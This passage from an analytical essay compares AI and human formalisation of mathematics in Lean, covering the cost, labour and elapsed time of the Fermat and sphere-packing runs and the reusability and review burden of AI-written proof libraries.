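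Milikić and colleagues ran the full system and several reduced versions. Some versions had no queue, so the model chose what to work on, and some replaced the special Lean tools with a plain command line. They used Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5 on two short papers. One paper describes all Pythagorean triples (whole numbers with a² + b² = c²) with a single set of polynomials. The other proves the Cramér–Wold theorem, that the probabilities of all half-spaces determine a probability distribution. Each run could call the model at most 2,000 times and counted as a failure if it reached that limit.

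The *LeanFlow Poster* gives the results for four versions of the system on each paper:

| Model and measure | Version | Pythagorean triples | Cramér–Wold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6, calls | full system | 1,043 | 1,278 |
| Kimi-K2.6, calls | three reduced versions | 1,561; two failed | all three failed |
| GPT-5.5, input tokens | full system | 14.3 million | 25.9 million |
| GPT-5.5, input tokens | three reduced versions | 14.3, 45.0 and 89.9 million | 32.8, 49.7 and 59.5 million |

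For Kimi-K2.6, success depended on the scaffold. Every version of the scaffold without the queue used all 2,000 calls and left the paper unfinished, so the spending on those runs produced no complete formalisation. GPT-5.5 finished with every version, but on the Pythagorean paper the most expensive version read more than six times as many tokens as the cheapest.

The number of calls is a poor measure of cost because calls vary in length and the two models' calls are different units. A call is a turn in OpenAI's command-line coding tool for GPT-5.5 and a single request to a server for Kimi-K2.6. Compiling doesn't count as a call. A limit on calls does cap output, since each turn could produce at most 65,536 tokens. The researchers' university ran Kimi-K2.6 on its own hardware at an estimated 1.44 Swiss francs per million output tokens, so 2,000 calls could produce at most about 190 francs'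 worth of output.

One $200 monthly subscription covered all the GPT-5.5 experiments, so Milikić and colleagues report calls and tokens for both models rather than converting them to a single currency. The two short papers show that cost can fall from one run to the next without a better or cheaper model. They are too few to show how much a queue would save on a project the size of the Fermat proof, where agents also have to coordinate.

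## Comparing time, labour and money with a human project

Many readers compared the AI run's 11 days on the Fermat result with the five years of a human formalisation project. Choosing a different human project, or measuring labour or money instead of time, can change the comparison enormously.

### How long human projects took

| Project | Proof assistant | Dates | Elapsed time | People | Lines |
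|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | Coq | 2000 to 2005 | 5 years | Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner; others not found | roughly 150,000 |
| Kepler conjecture | HOL Light and Isabelle | January 2003 to about 2014 | 11 years | not found | not found |
| Odd order theorem | Coq | May 2006 to September 2012 | 6 years 4 months | 15 authors | over 150,000 |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | Lean | began in 2020 | 1.5 years | not found | not found |
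| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem | Lean | 2023 | 3 weeks | a team led by Terence Tao; number not found | not found |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Buzzard) | Lean | October 2024 to September 2029 (funding) | unfinished | several authors; number not found | not found |

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the starting years and durations of the four oldest projects. The rough line count for the four colour theorem comes from Baanen and colleagues, who describe its code as similar in size to a 150,000-line library.

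Searches found no published total in person-years for any of these projects. For the odd order theorem, LRI, a computer science laboratory near Paris, describes a six-year effort of "almost fulltime work" that started in May 2006. *Des erreurs, des preuves, des caractères et un Coq* (Germoni, 2013) quotes the team's announcement that it finished on 20 September 2012. We can't tell from "almost fulltime" how many people were working at once. The project took about 6 person-years if it averaged one full-time person, or 95 if all 15 authors worked full-time throughout.

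#### What people were doing in those years

A "multi-year" formalisation project can include work besides the proof itself. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues report in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that they also developed a comprehensive set of reusable libraries to support the proof. A team that started with those libraries would have had much less to do.

Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture in 1998, but their proof did not appear in full until 2006. Hales had already announced the formalisation in January 2003, according to *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2015). Min and colleagues attribute the project's 11 years to the work of building a web of definitions and supporting lemmas around a single statement.

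The time spent on Buzzard's project is a poor guide to how much work its main proof takes. In his April slides, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026), he explains that he spent most of 2025 working with collaborators on a theorem about automorphic forms, the highly symmetric functions at the centre of the modern proof. He could have assumed the theorem, which mathematicians had known since the 1960s, but he chose to prove it because he wanted some of the proof's main objects to be in Mathlib. In early 2026 he concentrated on writing a detailed version of the argument for human readers and lecturing on it.

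Even the starting date is debatable. In *Formalizing Fermat*, a talk abstract from May 2025, Buzzard (2025) wrote that he had been working on the project "officially" for six months and unofficially for around a year. He had been talking about the idea since 2017.

#### Fast and slow projects

MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* quotes a post in which Buzzard says that Tao's team formalised a 33-page paper in three weeks, before it was submitted to a journal. That is 11 pages a week. The team that formalised the odd order theorem, whose original proof has 255 pages, took about 330 weeks, or 0.8 pages a week.

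The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project was therefore about 14 times as fast per page as the odd order theorem project. The faster team had Mathlib and one of the paper's authors, while the slower one had to build much of its own library. The choice of human project can therefore make the same AI system look fast or ordinary.

### Three ratios

It helps to keep three comparisons apart:

> elapsed-time ratio = calendar time of the human project ÷ calendar time of the AI run
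>
> labour ratio = hours people worked on the human project ÷ hours people worked on the AI run
>
> money ratio = cost of the human project ÷ cost of the AI run

A value above 1 for each ratio favours the AI. Suppose one person formalises a theorem in 100 working days, for $45,000 in salary. An AI system does the same job in 2 days, but needs 5 days of an engineer's time and costs $90,000 in total. The elapsed-time ratio is 50, the labour ratio is 20 and the money ratio is 0.5, so the AI run was faster and needed less human work but cost twice as much.

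### Why elapsed time flatters parallel work

Eleven days is 950,400 seconds, so the Fermat agents' six billion output tokens come to about 6,300 a second, day and night.

That speed is the combined rate of all the agents. If there were 50, each wrote about 126 tokens a second on average. At that rate, one agent would have needed 550 days to write the same number of tokens.

Buzzard's five-year grant is 166 times as long as the 11 days the agents took running side by side, but only 3.3 times as long as the 550 days they would have taken running one after another. The model, the number of tokens and their price would be the same in both cases.

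Doubling the number of agents could in principle halve the elapsed time without making the model any better at mathematics, but in practice agents get in each other's way and wait for each other's results. A short elapsed time is therefore partly evidence that the company had a good scaffold and a lot of chips available.

Agents run through nights and weekends, so eleven days of continuous work is 264 hours, or 33 working days for a person working eight hours a day.

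A human team can also finish in three weeks because many people work at once, though their total hours may be large. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of how much work a proof took, but it is still the right measure for someone waiting for the answer, such as a journal editor who needs to know whether a proof is correct.

### Labour on both sides

Nobody has formalised the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, so the human labour required can only be estimated. In his slides, Buzzard puts a full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages. Bernstein quotes two published rates for formalising a page. In 2008 Hales gave the standard benchmark as one week per page of textbook mathematics. In 2014 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison wrote that an expert in ideal circumstances could formalise half a page to a page in a long, uninterrupted day.

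Assuming 220 working days a year, those rates give:

| Rate | Work for 2,000 to 3,000 pages | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| One week per page | 2,000 to 3,000 weeks | 45 to 68 |
| Half a page to a page per day | 2,000 to 6,000 days | 9 to 27 |

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Both rates are older than Mathlib, and people should be faster now that they have it. But the rates are for formalising mathematics whose basic objects are already defined in the proof assistant or are easy to define, and Fermat's Last Theorem needs much harder definitions. Buzzard notes that the definition of a Riemannian manifold, a standard object in geometry, took the Mathlib community many months of thought, experiment and review.

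The AI side of the labour ratio is even less certain because Anthropic has not published staff hours. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, names four people who built Prove2Me: Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Anthropic says "a small team" at the company started the run. Some of these people also worked on the failed attempts or checked the result, but the time they spent is unknown.

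The labour ratio depends heavily on how much human work went into the AI project, as two invented cases show. If two people each spent half of every day of the run supervising the agents, they would have put in 11 working days, or 0.05 person-years, and the ratio would be between 180 and about 1,400. If five people spent six months on the platform, the failed attempts and the run, they would have put in 2.5 person-years, and the ratio would be between about 4 and 27.

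The low figure for human work applies to a user who already has a working platform and wants to prove another theorem, while the high figure is closer to the work it took to prove the first. The AI is ahead on both figures, and would still be ahead if the assumptions contained fairly large errors. Its run and preparation would have needed more than nine person-years of human work to exceed the lowest estimate of labour for a human project.

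### Money and the Fermat comparison

Buzzard's grant comes from EPSRC, the UK's public funder of engineering and physical sciences research. He gives the amount as £1 million, while Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, gives about £934,000, a difference too small to matter here. At an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound, £1 million is $1.35 million.

Dividing that by $300,000, the list price of the output tokens, gives a money ratio of 4.5. But the two sums paid for different work:

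| | Buzzard's project | AI run |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s | prove the whole theorem |
| Route | a modern proof, planned mostly by Richard Taylor | the argument of Wiles and Taylor, from a 1995 exposition |
| Mazur's theorem | assumed | proved in the case needed |
| Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet's theorems | avoided | proved in the cases needed |
| Modularity lifting, the central step | working towards a general theorem | proved in the case needed |
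| Other promises | additions to Mathlib and a document for exploring the proof | none |

Buzzard wrote his grant proposal in 2023, when most formalisation projects covered at most a few hundred pages. Formalising 2,000 technical pages looked possible but very slow, so he did not offer to do it. He compares his goal to formalising the papers of Wiles and Taylor–Wiles, about 150 pages, without formalising their references. (He is actually using a more modern argument, based on ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger.)

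His narrower goal makes the AI run look better value, because the grant was for a much smaller part of the proof. But only some of the grant is for the proof, since he also made other promises, which Xena confirms he still has to keep, and this makes the AI run look worse value.

#### How the ratio moves

The next table applies these adjustments one at a time or together. The AI cost is either the $300,000 for output or $1.2 million, the top of the plausible range once input tokens are included. The human cost is one of several estimates for comparable work.

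| Human cost | AI cost | Money ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grant: $1.35 million | $300,000 | 4.5 |
| The whole grant: $1.35 million | $1.2 million | 1.1 |
| Half the grant, assuming the rest is for other work: $675,000 | $1.2 million | 0.6 |
| Half the grant, scaled from 150 pages to 2,000: $9 million | $1.2 million | 7.5 |
| The whole grant, scaled from 150 pages to 3,000: $27 million | $300,000 | 90 |
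| 27 person-years at $100,000 each: $2.7 million | $1.2 million | 2.3 |
| 2,000 pages at $150 each: $300,000 | $1.2 million | 0.25 |

The last row uses another figure from Hales, who in 2008 put the cost of formalising a page at $150 "at an outsourced wage". His rate was one page a week, so the wage is $150 a week. Few people trained to formalise Mazur's theorem would accept that, so the row mainly shows that labour costs depend on who does the work and where.

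The scaled rows are weak for a different reason. They assume that every page takes the same amount of work, but 150 pages of Wiles may be much harder to formalise than 150 pages of the background. The agents also needed only special cases of the background theorems, so a person following the same plan could skip many of those pages.

The ratios range from 0.25 to 90, and more careful accounting won't reduce them to a single correct value, because the projects overlap but neither contains the other. Subtracting the extra work from one project wouldn't make the two jobs the same, since Buzzard's general modularity theorem and the agents' special case are different theorems on different routes.

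The right comparison depends on the decision. A funder who only wants a checked proof of the whole theorem should compare the AI cost with the cost of doing all of it by hand, and the AI is probably cheaper. The price of the AI run doesn't buy what Buzzard promised, so a funder who wants that can't yet calculate a cost ratio.

#### A case where the money ratio is clearer

Smaller jobs can be easier to price. Buzzard's slides describe a March 2026 run in which Archon, a group based in Beijing, formalised AI-written proofs of two research-level lemmas from First Proof, a set of test questions. The run took four days, produced 12,000 lines and cost $2,000.

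At a salary of $100,000 a year, $1,000 pays for about two days of a person's work. The AI was cheaper if a person would have needed more than two days for each lemma. Bernstein needed a few weeks for the proofs in each of his papers, so two days per lemma would be very fast. The money ratio is very probably above 1, unless the $2,000 leaves out a lot of staff time.

### What the AI run inherited

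The Fermat agents started with Mathlib, which people took eight and a half years to write, according to Buzzard's slides. They also had the 1995 exposition, the human proof for regular primes, Prove2Me, and files and a blueprint from Buzzard's project. Anthropic says the blueprint for that project's initial phase is 86 pages long.

The published literature provided a way to check the work as well as proofs to formalise. On day 8, an agent calculated how a symmetry of a modular curve acts on some special points and concluded that it fixed each of them. This contradicted a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper, so the agent rechecked its calculation and found the step it had missed. Without Ribet's paper, the mistake might have taken much longer to find.

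Writing a blueprint can also be a large part of the work. Min and colleagues say it takes experts a lot of time because a blueprint's style is closer to formal language than to textbook prose.

#### Human projects inherit most of this too

Human teams also use other people's work. Baanen and colleagues list the Liquid Tensor Experiment and polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa among the projects based on Mathlib, and call Mathlib crucial for Buzzard's project. Every project in the first table started from a published or nearly finished proof. Buzzard also had Taylor, who helped complete the original proof, to plan his route.

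This reply works when both sides had the same resources. It would be unfair to count Mathlib's eight and a half years against the AI run without also counting them against Buzzard's project. Leaving out the cost of training the model is also fair, up to a point, because a grant doesn't pay for a mathematician's education. But a mathematician, unlike a model, can't be copied 50 times.

A comparison of the two projects should count only the differences in what they had to work with. The agents had files and a plan from Buzzard's project, which his team had to write. They also had a platform that Buzzard's team didn't use. These were real advantages, but their value is hard to estimate.

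The reply fails when the human project is much older than the AI-assisted one. Min and colleagues compare a human formalisation of the prime number theorem, which took a year and a half and appeared in 2006, with the AI-assisted formalisation of a stronger version, which took three weeks. They offer the 26-fold difference in elapsed time as evidence that AI can speed up this work dramatically.

But later in the paper they point out that the AI project relied on Mathlib for most of its foundations, including complex analysis, and that people wrote its blueprint. The 2006 team had neither. Some of the factor of 26 is therefore due to two decades of library building and to the human-written blueprint. A simple ratio of times also ignores that the AI proved a harder theorem. The first omission overstates the AI's advantage and the second understates it, and there is no reason to think they cancel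 out.

The comparison for the odd order theorem has the same problem. The Tsinghua system formalised this theorem and three others in about six months, while the human team took more than six years to formalise the odd order theorem alone. This is one of the few cases where people and an AI have formalised the same famous theorem, but the AI project started 20 years later.

### Comparing a finished run with a forecast

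Buzzard's team hasn't finished, so the length of his grant doesn't show how long the project takes. The grant had been running for less than two years when the agents completed their proof in 11 days. Using that elapsed time instead of the grant's full length lowers the ratio from 166 to about 62, but this is no better, because it treats an unfinished project as if it had just ended.

There was no forecast for the theorem that the agents proved. In the project's FAQ, Buzzard expected to reach the 1980s results by September 2029. He was still confident of that in April 2026, but wrote that he could not "really see a path" to formalising the whole proof by September 2029. A ratio of 166 therefore compares the actual time for a complete proof with the planned time for part of a different one.

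Forecasts in this field also go out of date quickly. In the same slides, Buzzard argued that missing definitions were a serious bottleneck and that AI could not yet formalise them. He had asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, which his proof needs. Its first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right. By then, he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself.

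He then set AI developers two challenges, including formalising Mazur's theorem, from a 150-page 1977 paper. Four months later, the Fermat agents had proved the case they needed, but not the theorem in full generality. They didn't strictly meet the challenge, but they got much further than his slides suggested they would.

If an expert's four-month forecast about AI can be that far out, a five-year forecast of human work is unlikely to be much more reliable. Buzzard made his forecast in 2023, for people using the tools available then. He joked in his slides that he could spend the grant on a round-the-world cruise, come back in 2028 and formalise everything in a week with the tools available by then. A human team starting today would use AI for at least some of the work, so its time might be much closer to that of the AI run.

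The public hears about a publicly funded project when it begins and can see if it runs late. A company can wait until a run succeeds before announcing it, and can count the time from the start of the successful attempt. Anthropic's 11 days leave out the time spent on its failed attempts, while Buzzard's five years include the time his team spends on dead ends.

### What a fair baseline would need

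A fair comparison would have people and an AI system do the same job under the same conditions, with these things fixed in advance:

- the formal statement to prove, and the source text
- the version of Mathlib, and any other formal proofs that both sides may use
- whether the human team may use AI, and for what
- the finish, such as code that compiles and passes Comparator
- a log of everyone's hours, including time spent on blueprints, scaffolds, checking and abandoned attempts
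- a record of all spending, with the price of each token and each hour of work

The starting library can matter more than any other item on the list. Asher gives an example from the unit distance problem. The new argument is short, but it relies on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib didn't contain. A formal proof that assumed two results from class field theory took about 33,000 lines. The complete proof took 1.2 million, or 36 times as many. If one side could import those two results and the other had to prove them, the comparison would mostly measure the difference between their libraries.

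Existing projects most often lack logged hours. Bernstein found many papers that report the number of lines in a formal proof, but far fewer that report the time it took, and those gave little detail about how that time was spent. He asks other authors to publish their hours as he did. His record separates time spent on the formal proofs from time spent on the rest of the research, which took about a year across four papers.

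Nobody is likely to pay for a human baseline on the scale of Fermat's Last Theorem, which could take dozens of person-years. A baseline for a paper the length of Tao's is much more practical. At half a page to a page per day, an expert would take 33 to 66 days to formalise 33 pages, which would cost about $15,000 to $30,000 at a salary of $100,000. Ten such papers would cost $150,000 to $300,000, no more than the list price of the Fermat run's output tokens.

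The trial would need different people for each paper, or at least a rule about the order. Bernstein proved all the theorems of one paper in Lean and then again in HOL Light, and anyone who does that already knows the argument the second time. The trial would also have to include papers that need definitions missing from Mathlib. Otherwise it would test only the work for which AI systems already have the best starting point.

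## Asking whether the two outputs are equally useful

Anyone who compares a human project and an AI system by a time or cost ratio assumes that both made the same product. Suppose a person takes 30 days to formalise a theorem and writes definitions that later projects can import, while an AI system takes 3 days to write a proof that nobody can build on. The AI was ten times as fast at checking the theorem, but someone who needed the definitions can't calculate a ratio, because the AI didn't supply them.

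Passing Comparator shows only that a proof is correct, so it doesn't make the two outputs equally useful. The organisers of Lean's AI formalisation leaderboard use Comparator to decide which solutions count, but warn that they aren't trying to measure whether a system can write readable or reusable code.

### What else a human project can deliver

A good definition saves work for everyone who uses it later. Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions, but almost all other files in it rely only on a few proved properties of those numbers. Asher and Pellegrino (2026) point out in *Lean Census* that somebody could replace the construction without breaking those files. Lean users borrow the programming term API for the lemmas that let people use a definition without looking inside it.

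Formalising by hand can also improve the mathematics. Jeremy Tan formalised a number theory paper without help from language models. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) reports finding many errors and omissions in the paper's proof, and steps that could be simpler. He dealt with all of them in the finished code and moved a few of the code's lemmas into Mathlib.

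People also learn mathematics by formalising it, which is how the sphere-packing project began.

### The sphere-packing project and Gauss

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions is to centre them on a pattern of points called the E₈ lattice. This arrangement fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. According to a history by the Sphere Packing Project's maintainers, Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, met Viazovska after a lecture by Buzzard in November 2023. He hoped to learn the proof from its author by formalising it.

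The team started in early 2024. Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint, *Sphere Packing in Lean* (Birkbeck, Hariharan and colleagues), and other mathematicians soon joined. One of them, Seewoo Lee, had found a more algebraic proof of the last step, which the team used instead of Viazovska's. Hariharan wrote a master's thesis on another part of the argument. The team also wrote a tactic for arithmetic with complex numbers and added an important function, the Eisenstein series E₂, to Mathlib. In June 2025 they opened the project to volunteers, who later met every week in "packathons".

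AI companies offered to help that autumn, and the team welcomed them. Math Inc.'s agent Gauss filled 30 of the project's `sorry` placeholders, including a version of an integral that the team had struggled with for months. The company submitted some of these proofs and then stopped writing to the team. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and told him that Gauss had finished the dimension 8 proof.

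Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that Gauss proved everything that remained in five days, when the team had expected to need six more months. It also reports that Gauss then formalised the 24-dimensional theorem from the original paper in two weeks, and cut the code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

*Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for dimension 8 alone, the project grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and that a clean-up reduced this to 60,000. The team wrote the first 20,000 lines, and Gauss had both these and the team's blueprint. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. wrote in *Discussion for Autoformalization* (Hariharan, 2026), a thread on Lean's Zulip chat, that the company had not changed the blueprint or given Gauss any mathematical hints.

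Six months is about 36 times as long as five days. But the team wanted code it could maintain and others could reuse, and Gauss did not produce that in five days.

#### Why the team threw the code away

The team checked that Gauss had not changed any of their definitions and had used only the standard axioms. They also ran the code through a separate checker before announcing the result jointly with Math Inc. in February.

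The proof was correct, but at around 50,000 lines the submission was too long to merge. In another Zulip thread, *Weekly Packathons @ CMU* (Hariharan, 2025), Hariharan set out a plan for volunteers to tidy and submit the code in pieces. He asked for a few hundred lines at a time and never more than 1,000, which meant at least 50 submissions. Math Inc. had first tried to split the code into three parts, but the parts depended on each other, and Gauss had used a newer version of Lean than the project.

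Chris Birkbeck, one of the maintainers, asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to list Gauss's new definitions. Codex found 161, and most of those Birkbeck looked at had no API. One was a narrower version of a definition already in Mathlib. Birkbeck thought people had written all the key definitions in the proof.

Hariharan and colleagues describe other faults. Some proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others established trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss also repeated arguments that a person would have turned into one lemma. Gauss did prove a general theorem about modular forms that the main result didn't need, and Birkbeck wants that theorem in Mathlib eventually. But by April the team had found the code harder to clean up than to generate.

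In October, Jeremy Avigad, who is close to the team as Hariharan's PhD adviser, wrote with colleagues that cleaning up the code had been more trouble than it was worth. The team threw it away and wrote its own, "still with ample help from AI", so its objection was to this particular code, not to using AI. The discarded proof did show that the team's definitions were good enough to prove the theorem.

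#### Credit and motivation

In March, Avigad (2026) had already called the formalisation on its own "close to worthless" in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. He quotes Matt Ballard, who called the episode "drive-by proving". The project leaders worried that the company would declare the job done and that nobody would then have a reason to improve the code.

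Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that the team had planned to base a student's thesis on part of the formalisation. Poiroux told the magazine that the company, in its excitement, had not fully considered the consequences. Math Inc. did cooperate on sharing the credit, and Avigad was cautiously optimistic in March. By October he and his co-authors were calling the episode an attempt to "hijack" the project.

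### How reusable is AI-written code?

In spring 2026 Vasily Ilin and Brian Nugent had Claude Code formalise Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, according to which certain algebraic invariants of a space are zero above its dimension. They wrote the formal statement themselves and gave the agent a textbook proof. They describe the result in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026).

The agent had a complete proof of about 5,000 lines after nine days. One of the two researchers, an expert on Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing it as library code, and agents spent about two weeks responding to the review. The whole project took 36 days, so the first complete proof took a quarter of the total time.

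The agent wrote 62 definitions, and the reviewer thought only one was done properly. One of the bad ones gave a new name to the statement that a number is less than the dimension of a space. Lean's automatic tactics match familiar expressions, so the new name could stop them from working.

The agents made every specific change to a theorem that the reviewer asked for, but found almost no similar improvements on their own. The definitions did not noticeably improve. When the reviewer asked for an API for cohomology, a central tool in the proof, the agents added a narrow lemma whenever a proof needed one and ended up with almost 800 lines. This is one reviewer's opinion of one project, and newer models may do better.

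Asher and Pellegrino looked for similar patterns in whole libraries. They counted how often other declarations in the same library use each declaration, and how many declarations are private, meaning no other file can use them.

| Library | Written by | Share of text in declarations used exactly once | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | people | 36% | 4.1% |
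| PhysLib | people | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 61% | 37.1% |

"People" here means that people review every contribution, even if AI drafted some of it. The two groups differ clearly in private declarations, but less clearly in the other column, because two of the AI libraries fall within the human range.

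The purpose of the code may explain some of the differences. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library, and these resemble the AI-written proofs in structure. But only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, so purpose probably doesn't explain the difference in the share of private declarations.

### Review moves the cost from writing to reading

Mathlib could in principle accept the best AI-written code, but people have to read it first. The Next Web, relying on Buzzard's account, reports that the library does not currently accept reviews by AI. Its reviewers are also reluctant to read AI-generated code, because most such submissions are poor. In September Mathlib had around 3,000 open requests to add or change code, more than 600 of them active in the review queue.

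Anthropic acknowledges that its Fermat code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Splitting the code into pull requests of 1,000 lines, the sphere-packing project's limit, would produce more than 13,000 of them, over four times Mathlib's whole backlog.

Ilin and Nugent's project gives a rough idea of the labour involved. If one expert can review 5,000 lines a week, the Fermat code's 13.4 million lines would take 2,680 weeks, or about 61 person-years at 44 working weeks a year. On the previous section's estimates, formalising the theorem by hand might take 9 to 68 person-years. Reviewing the AI's code to library standard could therefore take as much labour as writing a formal proof by hand.

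This calculation assumes that the week of review was full-time and that the same rate applies to the Fermat code. Reviewers could go much faster if they read only the definitions and statements and let the kernel check the proofs, but they would then miss duplicated arguments and proofs that are hard to maintain.

A company pays for the tokens, but volunteers and academics do much of the reading, and they may have had no say in whether the company wrote the code. A ratio that counts only the work done before the proof compiles leaves out their time.

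AI can do some of the tidying. The system in *Proof-Refactor* improved the readability and structure of AI-written competition proofs by moving parts of them into separate lemmas. Ilin and Nugent's agents also handled precise requests well. They had much more difficulty deciding which definitions a library should have, and mistakes in those decisions cause the most work later.

### The dispute over formalising everything

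Avigad, Buzzard and their five co-authors want almost all of mathematics to be formalised eventually, but they object to doing it as quickly as possible. They start from the claim that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. When nobody doubts a theorem, as with sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem, the value of formalising it has to come from something other than confirming that it is true. A good formalisation can help people generalise a result, connect it to another field or find a better way to organise the theory.

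Code that does none of this wastes the money spent on it. They also write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." A large, unusable library could discourage people from doing the work properly and disrupt the norms that research depends on. They fear this could set the field back decades and be hard or even impossible to recover from.

The evidence that a poor formalisation prevents a better one is mixed. The sphere-packing team still wrote its own version and Buzzard is continuing with Fermat's Last Theorem, but both projects were well under way when the AI proofs appeared. It is hard to count the projects that people never start because a company has already announced the theorem.

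Justin Asher supports a proposal by Jared Duker Lichtman of Math Inc. for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, and argues for starting now. He writes that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that they can build only on what somebody has already formalised. At present, each group formalises the same background separately, in incompatible forms. In Asher's version, the project would build one public library, independent of any company, with one definition of each concept and one proof of each result.

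Asher concedes that the Fermat code would be difficult to build on, because it proves background theorems only in the special cases it needs. He and Avigad's group both want a shared library that people and machines can use, but they disagree about whether to begin a huge coordinated effort before AI systems have shown that they can write good definitions.

Lichtman estimates that all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. Writing them would cost about $220 million at the Fermat run's 2.2 cents of output per line, or $7.7 billion at the algebraic combinatorics textbook's 77 cents per line. Reviewing them at 5,000 lines a week would take about 45,000 person-years. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the plan needs either automated review or a library that people mostly don't read.

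A library that people don't read might still be useful to AI systems. Ilin and Nugent suggest that agents could search a large collection of narrow lemmas for what they need. Birkbeck joked in the Zulip thread that an AI might not mind looking inside every definition, so it might not need an API at all. If most future users are agents, human standards of tidiness may matter less. But with poor definitions, agents would still use extra tokens whenever they had to prove that two versions of the same idea agree.

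#### Axiom's claim for its Stacks library

Axiom presents its Lean version of the Stacks Project as the kind of library Asher wants. It calls the code the largest "integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built". The company says researchers and AI agents can import its definitions and theorems directly into new proofs.

The design partly supports the claim. The original text has a permanent four-character tag for each item, and Axiom uses these tags to link every Lean declaration to the matching passage. A reader can therefore find the statement that a piece of code is meant to express, which is much harder in the Fermat code.

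But links and a good source text don't guarantee that the definitions are general or have useful APIs. Asher and Pellegrino left Axiom's libraries out of their measurements because these take a lot of resources to build and analyse. Axiom has described what it designed the library to do, but independent reviews and other people's projects that import the library would be better evidence that the design succeeded.

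### When correctness alone is valuable

Sometimes people mainly need a reliable answer. Axiom's work on the Unbalanced Group Theorem is a good example, because John Walter's published proof was wrong. Cook (2026) explains the theorem in a blog post with the same title.

For a finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is one that stays the same when the rest of the group acts on it.) If t is a non-identity element that is its own inverse, the elements that commute with t form a subgroup called the centraliser of t. G is unbalanced if, for some such t, the centraliser's largest normal subgroup of odd size does not lie inside O(G).

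For example, let G be the group of even permutations of the numbers 1 to 7. G is simple, so O(G) contains only the identity. Let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The rotations of 5, 6 and 7 commute with t and form a normal subgroup of size 3 in its centraliser. That subgroup does not lie inside O(G), so G is unbalanced.

The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups with this property. Axiom devoted the paper accompanying its formalisation to a new proof of the theorem. Mathematicians can study that proof and the counterexamples to Walter's argument without importing any of the 43.1 million lines, so both are valuable even if nobody reuses the code.

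The Fermat proof had no comparable effect. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers. Many intermediate results differed in scope or wording, but none of the differences he investigated showed an error in the papers or the code.

Formal proofs are also valuable when the written proof is too hard to read. Avigad and colleagues describe OpenAI's prose proof for the Navier–Stokes equations as mostly incomprehensible, but write that the Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

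The value of formally checking a proof depends on how much doubt there was beforehand. Buzzard was 99.9% sure of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so formalising it could remove at most 0.1 percentage points of doubt. Someone might be only 80% sure of an AI-written proof that nobody has read. Checking that proof could remove up to 20 percentage points of doubt, 200 times as much, even if the code was untidy.

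### Practical tests of usefulness

The most obvious test is how much of the code other people import. A number theory project on Reservoir, which three AI systems formalised in one working day in June 2026, takes its general results from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. That is one case of reuse, but a useful count would cover many projects, exclude those by the library's own developers, and record which declarations each project uses.

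Use within a library is a poor measure of usefulness. Of the libraries Asher and Pellegrino measured, Mathlib has the most declarations that are unused within the library itself, because it provides results for users elsewhere.

A second test is how much work it takes to move the code to a new version of Lean, measured in hours, tokens and changed lines. The project that uses Tau Ceti moved to a newer version six days after its agents wrote the code. In *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026) shortened 60 proofs while keeping them valid in every version of Lean that the competition required. Large libraries are harder to update because a change to one definition can break thousands of proofs. According to Asher, building the Fermat code takes about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine, so even finding out what an update has broken takes a lot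 of computing time.

The share of definitions that Mathlib accepts would test their quality more directly. If Mathlib accepted only the one definition that Ilin and Nugent's reviewer approved of, the share would be 1 in 62. But the share can also be low because the review queue is long, or because some good definitions are too specialised for Mathlib. Until the queue is shorter, experts could grade a random sample of definitions instead.

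People could also test a library by using it. For the Stacks code, they could choose several new theorems in algebraic geometry and have the same AI system formalise each twice, starting afresh each time, once with Axiom's library and once with only Mathlib. The difference in tokens and human hours would be what the library saves its next user.

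## Deciding what one success says about a trend

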